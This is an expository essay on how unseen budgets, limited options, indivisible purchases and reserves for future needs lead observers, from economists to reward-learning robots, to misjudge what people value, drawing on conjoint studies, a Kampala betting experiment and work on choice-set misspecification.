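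*The perils of ignoring the budget constraint in single-unit demand models* (Pachali, Kurz and Otter, 2019) explains why the standard model leaves out budgets. The model assumes that utility rises linearly with the money a person has left, so the budget adds the same amount to the value of every option and cancels out when the person compares them. This is harmless as long as the person can afford everything in the survey. Once a price exceeds the budget, the person can't choose that product however much they like it, and the budget no longer cancels out.

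*Omitted budget constraint bias and implications for competitive pricing* (Pachali, Kurz and Otter, 2023) used a later survey about high-end laptops to estimate each respondent's budget along with their preferences. Respondents reported their budgets and finances, and the model allowed for errors in the stated budgets. It fitted the choices substantially better than the standard model and gave more accurate prices. A more flexible model that gives every price level its own effect could in theory detect the budgets without information about them, but it performed poorly with the limited data a real survey provides.

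The example with evenly spread incomes suggests one way to reconcile these results with the car study. They seem to conflict because, if forgetting the budget makes people look too sensitive to price, a company should conclude that it has to keep its prices low. But in that example, the researcher overestimated price sensitivity and still underestimated the sales that a price rise would lose. A textbook rule puts a single seller's best price at E/(E − 1) times its unit cost, where E is the size of the elasticity. That is about four times the cost with the fitted elasticity of −1.33, but less than two and a half times with the true −1.74. These multiples are rough, since elasticity changes as the price moves. But if many laptop buyers have budgets close to the prices in the survey, they will stop buying at about the same price, and a company that expects to lose them gradually will set its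 price too high.

Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, asked people first which product they preferred and then whether they would buy it. Respondents considered their budgets only when answering the second question. The standard model again led to prices that were too high. The first answer therefore shows researchers what people prefer before they consider what they can afford, though people can name an expensive favourite without having to pay for it.

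### What a robot thinks the person could have done

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) introduced the problem to machine learning. They built on the reward-rational choice framework, in which a robot's designer may have to guess which options a person had, and studied what happens when that guess is wrong.

In their opening example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy wrapping and a cheaper, duller pack that contains more. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that believes the shopper compared the two will infer that this person likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

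Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the flashy pack being worth 1 more or 1 less to the shopper than the dull one. With β = 1, the first purchase of the flashy pack raises the probability that the shopper prefers it from 50 to 73 per cent, and five purchases raise that probability above 99 per cent. If the robot's model included the fact that the shopper had seen only one pack, the probability would stay at 50 per cent, because a person with one option will take it whatever they value.

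If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot can detect that the list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe default. Other mistakes in the list can't be detected this way. To compare them, the researchers ran simulations on four square grids of 400 cells, in which a simulated person chose a route from the top left corner towards a goal in the bottom right. Some cells contained lava, in varying amounts. Reaching the goal was worth 2, and the person disliked both lava and long routes, but the robot had no information about how the person felt about either.

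For each trial, the researchers drew one list of routes that the person had and another that the robot assumed the person had. The person picked the best route on the real list, and the robot inferred a reward function from that choice twice, once using each list. It then planned a route under each reward function. Regret is how much worse the plan based on the assumed list was than the plan based on the real list, judged by the person's true values. Regret can be negative, since a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident in the true reward function.

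| Robot's list compared with the real one | Was the best route open to the person? | Label | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | A1 | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | A2 | −0.04 |
| Some routes missing, others added | Yes | A3 | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | B2 | 0.23 |
| Some routes missing, others added | No | B3 | 2.06 |

The best route here means the best one on either the person's list or the robot's. The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list usually did not change what the robot did. Mean regret was also close to zero when the best route was open to the person, but it was higher when the best route was only on the robot's list. The peanuts and the goods that people would have bought if they could afford them are both examples of the latter, where the robot's list includes options the person did not have.

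Freedman and colleagues also proved that a robot's errors about the choice set cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must pick the same option from either list, and for any two lists, the case where the first is real and the robot assumes the second must be as likely as the reverse. Suppose the robot earns 3 when it assumes a short list and 5 when it assumes a long one. If the long list is real and the robot assumes the short one, it earns 3 instead of 5, so its regret is 2. If the short list is real and the robot assumes the long one, the person still makes the same choice, so the robot earns 5 instead of 3 and its regret is −2. Because the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

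Neither condition is likely to hold for budgets. An observer who works from a shop's catalogue will list things that poorer customers can't buy but will rarely miss things that they can, so most of the errors are in one direction. People with little money also tend to choose differently when they can afford more. Someone studying purchases therefore can't rely much on the theorem. The same is true of the researchers' tentative advice to give robots long lists, on the grounds that this makes the worst class of error less likely, because their evidence comes from lists drawn at random. In the car market, the mistake was to put every model on every household's list, and in Pesendorfer and colleagues' simulations, the error in price sensitivity grew as the number of products increased.

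Freedman and colleagues accept that random lists are unrealistic, and they tested one human bias directly on a fifth grid. People often take "goal" to mean the place where they have to finish, so the simulated person considered only routes that ended there. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person overlooked it and demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the safe route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666, a third of what reaching the goal was worth.

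The worst results came when the robot's list included better routes that the person could not take and left out worse ones that they could. In one case, the person could take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. Similarly, a tenant might rent a damp flat because the only other landlord who would accept them had a worse one. An observer who knows about the dry flats across town, but not about the worse one, might conclude that the tenant prefers damp flats.

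Regret in this class averaged 2.06 across only 24 trials, with a maximum of 24.7. A few trials with very high regret pulled up the average.

### Differences that people do not notice

Later work on reward learning often still takes the list of options as given. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose environments and kinds of feedback so that a robot learns as much as possible about what a person wants. It uses the same reward-rational framework and models a person demonstrating a task as able to take any of the available actions at each step. A person too weak or too far away to take one of them would appear to have decided against it.

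Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines a related problem, in which people see both options but may overlook an important difference between them. This can easily happen when someone compares two answers from a chatbot and one contains a subtle mistake. Xing writes the odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 as

$$\log \frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much of that difference they notice, and η is a pull towards one option that has nothing to do with its value, such as a familiar format. When β and η are both zero, people choose each option half the time, and an observer who assumes that they noticed everything records the two as equally good. These people seem to have no preference, unlike the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts.

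If people notice some differences more easily than others, the observer can get the ranking wrong. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is better than B, which is better than C. People choose A 60 per cent of the time over either B or C, because A's advantages are hard to see. They choose B over C 88 per cent of the time, because C's faults are obvious. Most people choose the better answer in every comparison, but when the observer fits a single score to each answer, B scores higher than A because it beats C by a wider margin.

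Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, would add up to zero apart from chance. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Mismatches around loops made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could different people voting on different questions. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

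How long people take to decide may help distinguish a small difference from an overlooked one. Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. This task tested eyesight rather than values, though, and someone who misses a mistake in a chatbot's answer may not slow down.

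## All-or-nothing options

Robert's rule of buying whatever saves more lives per dollar than the shadow price λ works only if he can buy a fraction of any option. Machines, transplants and roofs cannot be bought in fractions, so people who make good decisions often break the rule. An observer who expects them to follow it will attribute the exceptions to values those people do not hold.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes two such exceptions. In the first, Robert's list includes an option that would save 100,000 people for $200 million, or $2,000 per life. This is far better value than the dialysis machine, but he cannot buy it because his budget is only $100 million. An observer who looks only at cost per life would conclude that he values these people at most 1/250 as much as those he saves for $500,000 each. If he could buy part of the programme, he would spend nearly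 his whole budget on it and save about 50,000 people.

In the second case, Robert has $4 million left after taking his other best opportunities. The next option would save 15 lives for $5 million, which he doesn't have, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million instead. He has passed up the chance to save lives at about $333,000 each and paid $500,000 each to save others. Judging by cost per life, he seems to value each of the fifteen people at most two-thirds as much as each of the eight.

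Yudkowsky points out that this Robert still buys the best options he can afford, just as someone with a consistent price per life would. But he may be able to save more people by moving from the $4 million option to the $5 million one, which saves seven more people for another $1 million. If he has already bought something that costs $1 million and saves fewer than seven people, he should cancel it to pay for the switch. Purchases near his cut-off of $500,000 per life save only two people per million, so replacing $1 million of them this way would save five more people overall.

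### When the best value for money is the wrong thing to buy

Suppose Robert has $10 million and three options, each of which he must take in full or not at all. Mathematicians call this kind of choice the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to fit into a bag.

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Lives per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million | 12 | 2 |
| B | $5 million | 9 | 1.8 |
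| C | $5 million | 9 | 1.8 |

If he starts with A, the best value for money, he saves 12 people and has $4 million left, which is too little for B or C. If he buys B and C instead, he spends his whole budget and saves 18. If the options were divisible, he would buy all of A and four-fifths of B, saving 19.2. He should therefore skip A when the options are all-or-nothing, even though he should buy it first when they are divisible.

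An observer sees Robert refuse A and wants to know how much he cares about the people it would have saved. Let w be the weight he gives each of them, compared with a weight of 1 for each person that B or C would save. An observer who compares value per dollar reasons that A must have looked no better than B:

$$\frac{12w}{6} \le \frac{9}{5}, \quad \text{so} \quad w \le 0.9$$

But Robert was choosing between whole baskets, and the only basket containing A that he could afford was A by itself. His choice therefore implies only that

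$$12w \le 9 + 9, \quad \text{so} \quad w \le 1.5$$

Robert counts every life equally, so the true value of w is 1, which the first observer has ruled out. He would have been right to refuse A's patients even if he had cared 40 per cent more about them than about other patients.

Comparing accounts from years with different budgets helped distinguish Robert from Ruth, who would rather keep her money than pay more than $600,000 per life. With all-or-nothing options, the same comparison produces a strange record.

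| Budget | Best basket | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | B or C | 9 |
| $6 million to $9 million | A | 12 |
| $10 million | B and C | 18 |
| $11 million to $15 million | A and either B or C | 21 |
| $16 million or more | A, B and C | 30 |

As his budget grows in steps of a million, Robert buys A, drops it and then buys it again. Someone reading the accounts might think he had lost interest in A's patients for a year. The shadow price is also less useful here, because no single figure describes what extra money is worth to him. The tenth million saves six more people, the eleventh saves three, and the twelfth saves nobody.

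The bound of 1.5 assumes that Robert found the best basket. With three options he can check all eight combinations by hand, but with thirty there are more than a billion. Tshuva proves in *A Model of Indivisible Consumption Categories* that a shopper's version of the problem, in which each category of spending has a minimum cost, is NP-complete. This means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Tshuva suggests that people with middling wealth may make the most mistakes, since the poor can afford few combinations and the rich can buy from every category. The proof concerns the hardest cases, though, and a computer could search thirty options without much trouble. A busy administrator without a computer might work down the list in order of value for money.

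That administrator would buy A and save 12 people. An observer who assumed that the administrator had compared whole baskets would conclude that 12w is at least 18, so each of A's patients counts for at least 1.5. But the administrator may count everyone equally, as Robert does. The observer's error would then be the opposite of the one caused by assuming that a careful chooser uses a rule of thumb.

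### Why a yes or no gives only a bound

When people can adjust how much they buy, their choices show fairly precisely how much they value one more unit. A baker who buys flour at $2 a kilogram will keep buying until another kilogram is worth less than that to her. If she stops at thirty, the thirtieth was worth about $2. She can't buy part of a $4,000 oven. Buying it implies that it is worth at least $4,000 to her, but it might be worth $4,100 or $40,000. If she could afford the oven but doesn't buy it, it is worth at most $4,000 to her. If she couldn't afford it, her refusal doesn't limit how much it might be worth to her.

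The same limitation applies to many public decisions, such as when a government sets a speed limit or a health service approves a medicine. It is also why Robert's choices were consistent with any price between $500,000 and $600,000 when his list had no options between those amounts.

Observing more choices narrows the range if they offer different trade-offs. With $10 million, Robert refused A, so w is at most 1.5. With $6 million, he bought A when he could have bought B, so 12w is at least 9 and w is at least 0.75. Suppose he then has to choose between saving eight patients like A's and nine like B's, at the same cost. He would choose the eight only if w were at least 9/8, or 1.125. Because his true weight is 1, he chooses the nine, and the observer now knows that w is between 0.75 and 1.125.

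This last choice was especially informative because it halved the remaining range. An observer who could keep setting such choices would need only ten to reduce a range of 0.75 to less than 0.001. The field officers in the Nairobi stove trial did something similar when they raised or lowered the price after each answer. An observer who has to rely on choices that happen to arise learns much more slowly. If the terms of ten choices fall at random across the same range, the gap around the true value will still be about 0.14 wide on average. Watching the baker replace her oven every few years at the same price would not narrow the range at all.

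These calculations also assume that nobody chooses by mistake. If Robert accidentally picks the wrong option once, the observer will permanently rule out the true value. The noisy-choice model avoids this by treating each answer as evidence, which later answers may contradict, but it can't give a finite estimate from purchases alone without further assumptions. The higher the oven's value, the more likely the baker was to buy it, so the value that best fits a single purchase is infinite. To get a sensible estimate, the observer has to assume at the start which values are plausible, and after one purchase the estimate depends mostly on that assumption.

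### Choices that no fixed weights can explain

So far the observer has looked for the right weight for each person or feature, but sometimes no weights fit the choices. Suppose a travel agent sells three package holidays: ten days by the sea, ten days in the mountains, or four days of each. We can write these as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with days by the sea first. A customer who can afford all three chooses (4, 4), although it is two days shorter.

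Choosing four days in each of two places over ten days in one is sensible for someone who enjoys the first days in a place more than the later ones. If the value of a stay is the square root of its length in days, one ten-day stay is worth about 3.16, while two four-day stays are worth 2 + 2 = 4.

An observer who scores holidays by a weighted sum gives each day by the sea a weight of a and each day in the mountains a weight of b. For (4, 4) to score at least as high as both of the others,

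$$4a + 4b \ge 10a \quad \text{and} \quad 4a + 4b \ge 10b$$

Adding these inequalities gives 8(a + b) ≥ 10(a + b), which is impossible if both weights are positive, so the observer must call the choice a mistake. If the customer books the same holiday every year, the noisy-choice model, restricted to weights of zero or more, fits best when both are zero. The customer then seems to choose at random and care about neither place.

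Allowing negative weights makes the inference worse. The inequalities then have a solution, in which the customer dislikes both places and picked the shortest holiday to see as little of them as possible. This explanation correctly predicts every booking so far, but if the travel agent began selling a holiday with six days in each place, the observer would wrongly expect the customer to avoid it.

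The trouble comes from selling the holidays only as packages. If customers could split ten days as they liked, this one would choose five of each, worth 4.47. The observer could then fit equal weights without calling the choice an error, because equal weights give every ten-day holiday the same score. They would still describe the customer's tastes poorly.

A learner can avoid the problem by allowing for diminishing returns. Suppose it models the value of a stay of x days as xᵏ, where k = 1 gives a plain sum and k = ½ gives the square root. If the customer likes both places equally, choosing (4, 4) implies that 2 × 4ᵏ is at least 10ᵏ, so k is at most about 0.76. This is another bound, and the observer would need choices among other packages to find out how quickly the customer's enjoyment falls.

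### How someone who dislikes risk can want to gamble

Lumpy purchases can also make people appear to enjoy risk. Suppose a man has $50 and needs a roof that costs $100. The utility of having m dollars for ordinary spending is √m, and the roof would add 20. If he buys the roof whenever he can, the utility of his money is

$$V(m) = \begin{cases} \sqrt{m} & \text{if } m < 100 \\ 20 + \sqrt{m - 100} & \text{if } m \ge 100 \end{cases}$$

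Someone offers him a fair bet of his $50 on a coin toss. If he refuses, he keeps the $50, which is worth √50, or about 7.07, to him. If he accepts, he is equally likely to get the roof, worth 20, or end up with nothing, worth 0. The average is 10, so he should take the bet.

He doesn't enjoy risk. If no roof were for sale, he could only spend the 100 he won on other things, which would be worth √100, or 10, to him. The bet would then be worth 5, and he would refuse it. People with the same tastes but different amounts of money would also refuse fair bets.

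| Money | Stake on a coin toss | Utility if he refuses | Average utility if he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| $50 | $50 | 7.07 | 10 |
| $200 | $50 | 30 | 29.66 |

The man with $10 could not buy the roof even if he won, and the man with $200 could buy it even if he lost. A financial adviser who took the middle man's bet as a sign that he liked risk might put the man's savings into volatile shares, which would suit him badly once he had his roof.

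Economists came to this explanation through the older question of why many people pay to avoid risk by buying insurance and also pay to take it by buying lottery tickets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that utility rises with wealth along a curve that bends downwards in some places, where people avoid risk, and upwards in others, where they seek it. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman’s Risky Methodology*, quotes their answer to the objection that nobody consults a "wiggly utility curve" before buying a ticket. They replied that people only had to behave as if they did, and that the theory should be judged by its predictions. But the cause of the bends matters to an observer who wants to know what gamblers value.

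Ng (1965), in *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?*, traced the upward bend in the utility curve to goods that people can only buy whole. The gambler may still dislike risk in all ordinary spending, as the man with the roof does. *A Note on the Joint Occurrence of Insurance and Gambling* (2008) uses indivisible goods to derive a curve like Friedman and Savage's, and finds that the very poor and the very rich do not gamble. It also gives examples where the argument can fail, such as when the good comes in a continuous range of qualities. If the man could buy half a roof's worth of protection for $50, he would have less reason to bet.

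Most real gambles are worse than fair, but he may still accept them. He will stake his $50 on any chance of doubling it above 35.4 per cent, since 0.354 × 20 is about 7.07. At a 40 per cent chance, he loses $10 on average but is still right to play. Patel and Subrahmanyam (1977) argued more generally in *Utility Theory and Participation in Unfair Lotteries* that lumpy luxuries can lead consistent consumers to accept unfair lotteries.

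The main objection is that he has better ways to get $100. In 1980 Martin Bailey and two colleagues argued that anyone who can borrow or save should do that instead of gambling. Roger Hartley and Lisa Farrell replied in 2002 that gambling can still be rational if, for example, borrowing costs more than saving earns. So the explanation should apply mainly to people who can't borrow cheaply.

Crossley, Low and Smith (2016), in *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, tested this with a survey that followed about 6,100 British households between 1997 and 2006. In their model, only people who can almost afford a lumpy good buy lottery tickets, so winners should be unusually likely to spend the money on one. They compared gambling wins with inheritances of £100 to £5,000, and counted purchases of televisions, home computers and four kinds of kitchen and laundry appliance. Among households with no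 income from savings or investments, a win raised these purchases five times as much as an inheritance of the same size, while the two had similar effects among households with such income.

People might feel freer to spend a lottery win than an inheritance. To check this, Crossley and colleagues looked at people who had inherited money and had also won less than £100, which identified them as gamblers. Those without savings spent more of their inheritance on appliances than non-gamblers did, so the source of the money cannot be the whole explanation. But the sample included only 190 records of inheritances in this range among households without savings, and even fewer can have come from known gamblers. Households with savings also reported wins more often than those without, although they had little need to gamble to buy a fridge. Crossley and colleagues do not suggest that lumpy purchases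 are the main reason people gamble.

### Sports betting in Kampala

Herskowitz (2021), in *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs*, changed bettors' circumstances and measured whether they still wanted to bet, because what winners buy afterwards doesn't establish why they bet. The study covered 1,708 men in Kampala, Uganda, in 2015 and 2016. They were aged 18 to 40, bet regularly and worked for themselves in small businesses, usually earning about $30 a week. Researchers interviewed 957 of them five times over two months and the other 751 once.

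A typical ticket cost 35 cents and listed seven or eight predicted football results. If all of them were correct, it paid $55, but this happened only about 0.35 per cent of the time, so the ticket was worth 19 cents on average. The men spent an average of 12 per cent of their income on betting. When the researchers asked some of them how they would pay for a large purchase they had in mind, 25 per cent named betting as a likely source of the money, about as many as named a loan of any kind.

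Saving looks much better than betting if the money is safe. A man who put aside the price of six tickets a week would have $55 in about six months. If he bought the tickets instead, he would spend $109 in a year and have about a two in three chance of winning at least once. More than half of the men feared theft at home, though, and about 30 per cent felt pressure to spend their money. Betting returned about 55 cents for every dollar, so by Herskowitz's reasoning, even a perfectly patient man would do better to bet if he expected to lose more than 45 per cent of what he tried to save.

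The researchers measured demand without relying on what the men reported by offering them a choice between betting tickets and cash. The cash was worth less than the tickets' price but about as much as their average payout, so choosing the tickets was close to a fair bet. The men could take up to four tickets, or two in the single-visit study, and 46 per cent took the maximum.

The first experiment made saving easier by giving randomly chosen men a wooden box, nailed shut, with a slot for money. A month later, the box had lowered a combined measure of betting by 0.18 standard deviations, and the effect came from men who did not already own something similar. Nearly all of the drop was in the ticket offer, where the share of men taking the maximum fell by 14 percentage points, while the amount they reported betting barely changed. In the group that most of this evidence came from, the men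 who received boxes had wanted slightly more tickets to begin with, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Herskowitz found an effect of similar size in the other group, but it was less certain.

A box might lead people to spend less on everything, including betting. In the second experiment, interviewers therefore reminded some men of a large purchase they had said they wanted before offering them the tickets. They asked what it would cost, how much more money the man needed and where he would buy it. Other men answered the same questions after choosing. The reminder raised the share taking the maximum from 42 to 49 per cent. The increase was about 11 percentage points among men who found it harder to save and 2 points among the rest.

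The third experiment changed how much the men thought they could save. Interviewers went through each man's earnings and basic expenses with him and asked what he could realistically put aside each week. A quarter of the men raised their earlier estimate, and those who did so before the ticket offer were 44 per cent less likely to take the maximum. Nearly half lowered their estimate. The theory suggests that these men should have wanted more tickets, but they did not clearly do so. People may be slower to act on bad news about themselves, but only 683 men took part in this comparison, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about both groups.

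Herskowitz also found that men who planned more expensive purchases aimed for larger payouts, but the link was weak when the analysis followed the same man over time. Winnings raised what the men spent on their largest single purchase but had no clear effect on the rest of their spending. Most of the money did not appear in the spending or savings they reported. The effect on large purchases was stronger among men who had difficulty saving. For them, winning a week's income raised the chance of a purchase at least that large by about 7 percentage points, from roughly 26 per cent. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because the men did not win at random.

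### Enjoyment and misjudged odds

The men may have bet because they enjoyed it. Only 15 per cent gave fun as their main reason, compared with 79 per cent who said money, but money may sound like the more respectable answer. The researchers took away much of the fun by filling in the tickets and hiding the predictions, and the tickets were still popular. The budgeting experiment is harder to reconcile with enjoyment, because men who discovered that they had more money to spare wanted fewer tickets, when they should have wanted more of something they enjoyed.

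Herskowitz also compared betting with the football calendar, reasoning that people who bet for fun would bet more when there were more matches to follow. The calendar explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in spending. This is a weak test, because someone can enjoy betting just as much in a quiet week. The savings box results are more compatible with betting for enjoyment. Herskowitz suggests that the box affected responses to the ticket offer more than everyday betting because the pre-filled tickets had little appeal besides money. If so, the men probably did much of their spending in betting shops for other reasons.

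The other main rival explanation is that bettors overestimate their chances. Chegere, Falco and colleagues (2025), in *The Magic of the Game*, asked regular bettors in urban Tanzania to value sports bets and draws from an urn with identical odds. The bettors thought the sports bets were more likely to win and valued them more highly. A need for a large sum can't explain this difference, because the urn would meet that need equally well. Herskowitz cites similar evidence from American horse racing, where Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers found that misjudged odds explained the popularity of long shots better than a taste for large payouts did.

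Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, in *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets*, gave bettors in Brazil information about the true returns. The bettors had expected to get back about R$1.75 for every R$1 they staked, while the regulator's benchmark was R$0.85. The information lowered their expectations by 28 to 37 per cent, but reduced the share of a windfall they would bet by only 2.1 percentage points. This small reduction doesn't show that beliefs about the odds matter little, because a fall of that size from R$1.75 would still leave people expecting between R$1.10 and R$1.26, and so expecting to profit.

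Misjudged odds probably explain much betting, but they don't easily explain the results in Kampala, because neither a reminder about a planned purchase nor a conversation about household expenses changes the chance of predicting seven football results correctly. Herskowitz accepts that fun, addiction and misunderstanding all contribute, and the experiments can't show how much of the men's betting each explains.

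The causes can also combine. The man who needs a roof should refuse a 25 per cent chance of doubling his $50, but he will take it if he believes the chance is 40 per cent. With no roof to buy, he would take it only if he believed the chance was above 70 per cent. An observer who assumes the man knows the true odds will calculate that a quarter of the roof's value must be at least 7.07, and conclude that the roof is worth at least 28.3 to him, when its actual value is 20.

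## Money and options kept in reserve for later needs

Many of the men in Kampala were trying to turn a little money into a lump sum for later needs. Someone who already has a lump sum may refuse to spend it for the same reason. Suppose a man has $100. Treatment for his bad knee costs $60 and is worth 8 to him. There is a 30 per cent chance that his child will fall ill tomorrow, in which case a doctor would cost $80 and be worth 40. He can't borrow and, for simplicity, has no other use for the money.

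If he pays for the treatment, he gets 8 and has $40 left, too little for the doctor. If he keeps the money, he gets 0.3 × 40, or 12, on average, so he is right to refuse.

An observer who looks only at today sees a man with $100 turn down a $60 treatment, and concludes that the treatment is worth little to him. Limiting the choice set to what he can afford doesn't help, because he can afford the treatment. Tomorrow's record will probably reinforce the mistake, since there is a 70% chance that the child stays well, which would leave the man with his $100 unspent and his knee still bad.

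An observer who knew about the child could infer only that the treatment is worth no more than 12. The man would accept the treatment if the chance of illness were below 20 per cent, so a neighbour with the same values whose child's risk was that low would accept it. He would also accept it if he could insure against the doctor's bill, so he refuses partly because nobody sells him a policy. A fair policy would cost 0.3 × $80, or $24, and he could buy both the policy and the treatment for $84.

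### Saving against a risk

Economists call money that people set aside because the future is uncertain precautionary saving. The man with the bad knee saves because the doctor's bill is all-or-nothing, but people also do it when they can divide their spending as they like. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, uses a model with two periods. A person with wealth w spends c today. Tomorrow they spend the rest, plus or minus an uncertain amount y that averages zero. They choose c to

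$$\text{maximise } u(c) + E\big[v(w - c + y)\big], \quad \text{which requires} \quad u'(c) = E\big[v'(w - c + y)\big]$$

Here u and v are the utilities of spending today and tomorrow, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The risk makes the person save more if it raises the average marginal utility of money tomorrow. The main condition for this is that marginal utility is convex (v‴ > 0), meaning that being $50 short raises the value of an extra dollar by more than being $50 ahead lowers it.

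The economist Hayne Leland had identified this condition in 1968. Kimball added a measure of the motive's strength, −v‴/v″, and named it prudence. It describes how much someone prepares for uncertainty, while the standard measure of risk aversion, −v″/v′, describes how much they dislike it. A person with quadratic utility, for example, dislikes risk but does not save more because of it.

Suppose a woman has $200 for two days, cares equally about both and has logarithmic utility. With no risk, she spends $100 a day. If a coin toss will add $50 to tomorrow's money or take $50 away, her best plan is to spend $88.76 today and keep $111.24. A certain loss of $22.47 would make her cut today's spending by the same amount. An observer who doesn't know about the coin toss can explain her extra saving only by how much she cares about each day, and will calculate that she cares 25 per cent more about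 tomorrow than today.

### Waiting to find out

The man with the bad knee does even better if the treatment can wait a day. He keeps his $100, then pays the doctor if the child falls ill and has his knee treated if not. Waiting has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 8, or 17.6, compared with 8 for treatment today. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about wilderness. A government that builds on it can't restore it, but may later learn how much people valued it. So preserving it for now is worth more than a calculation based on today's best guess suggests. The OECD gives three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn more. The man's case meets all three, since he doesn't know whether the child will fall ill, can't get his $60 back and will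 know by tomorrow.

How the learning happens also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built. If the man could find out whether the treatment works only by starting it, he would not learn this by waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how it relates to Arrow and Fisher's. Dixit and Pindyck count everything gained by waiting, which for the man is 17.6 − 8, or 9.6, while Arrow and Fisher count only the benefit of learning. If he had to decide today how to use his money tomorrow, he would reserve it for the doctor and get 12, so learning adds 17.6 − 12, or 5.6.

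Dixit and Pindyck argue that a firm should invest now only if the investment is worth at least its cost plus the value of the option to invest later. In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and immediately starts making one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year the price will be $300 or $100 for ever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now gives an expected profit of $600 in present value. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises gives about $773, so the firm should wait. An observer who took the delay as a rejection of the project would infer that the firm discounts the future at more than 14 per cent a year, because the factory loses money on average only above that rate.

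Robert may face the same problem. In an online discussion of the example, one commenter supposed that Robert's money could grow and that chances to save lives came one at a time, from a range he didn't know in advance. Robert might then do best to save nobody now, invest the money and save many more people later.

Suppose a donor has $10 million and can spend it today at $200,000 per life, which would save 50 people. He believes that next year's best programme is equally likely to cost $100,000 or $500,000 per life. Waiting would save either 100 people or 20, an average of 60, even if the money earned no interest. So he waits, and this year's accounts show $10 million in the bank and no lives saved.

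If next year turns out badly, Robert will pay $500,000 per life after refusing to pay $200,000. By the reasoning of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, this pair of choices is wasteful. That is true in hindsight, but Robert had to choose before he knew how next year would turn out. But an administrator who said every year that he was saving for later needs, and never spent anything, would be hard to tell from one who simply liked a large balance.

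### Paying for dishes nobody orders

In these examples people know what they will want in each situation. In 1979 the economist David Kreps described people who have a preference for flexibility because they don't yet know their future tastes.

Suppose a diner is booking a table for tomorrow. Fish will be worth 10 to her if she turns out to be in the mood for it and 2 if she isn't. Steak will be worth 10 when she doesn't want fish and 2 when she does, and the two moods are equally likely. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 6 to her on average, and so is one that serves only steak. One that serves both is worth 10. In general, the value of a menu A is

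$$U(A) = \sum_{s} \pi_s \max_{x \in A} u(x, s)$$

where s is a mood, πₛ is its probability and u(x, s) is the value of dish x in that mood. Kreps proved that someone's choices between menus fit a formula of this kind if they meet two conditions. The person never prefers a menu to a longer one that includes everything on it. And if adding some dishes to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways.

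An observer at dinner sees the woman eat fish and pay more than the fish restaurant charges, so she seems either to have wasted her money or to like the decor. A traveller who buys refundable tickets and always makes the trip also seems to waste money.

The observer would learn more by watching her choose between restaurants, but could infer only the probability of each mood multiplied by how much she would want the dish in that mood. A rare craving can therefore add as much to a menu's value as a common mild liking. The condition about longer menus also fails for people who fear temptation. A smoker trying to quit may prefer a house without cigarettes, and an observer could mistake this for a lack of interest in smoking.

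A preference for keeping options open can also look like patience. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) considers a society that is unsure what it will want from its environment. Under certain conditions, the value of keeping options open has the same effect as a lower discount rate on future benefits. Someone studying a country that preserves its forests might therefore conclude that its people care unusually strongly about the distant future, when they are mainly unsure what they will want. Dixit and Pindyck's firm gives the opposite impression, because waiting makes it seem to care unusually little about the future.

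### Rent and other commitments

People may also have promised part of their income to a landlord or a lender. In 2007 Raj Chetty and Adam Szeidl studied what they call consumption commitments, such as housing, which people rarely change because of the costs of doing so. They showed that these commitments make people more averse to moderate risks but can also give them a reason to take gambles with large prizes.

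Suppose a tenant with logarithmic utility has $2,000 a month and pays $1,200 in rent. If moving were free, she would always spend 60 per cent of her income on housing, and she would pay about $23 to avoid winning or losing $300 on a coin toss. But she can't change her rent from month to month, so a win or loss changes the $800 she has for everything else by the full $300, and she would pay about $58 to avoid the toss. An observer who knew her income but didn't account for her rent would conclude that she was about two and a half times as averse to risk as she is.

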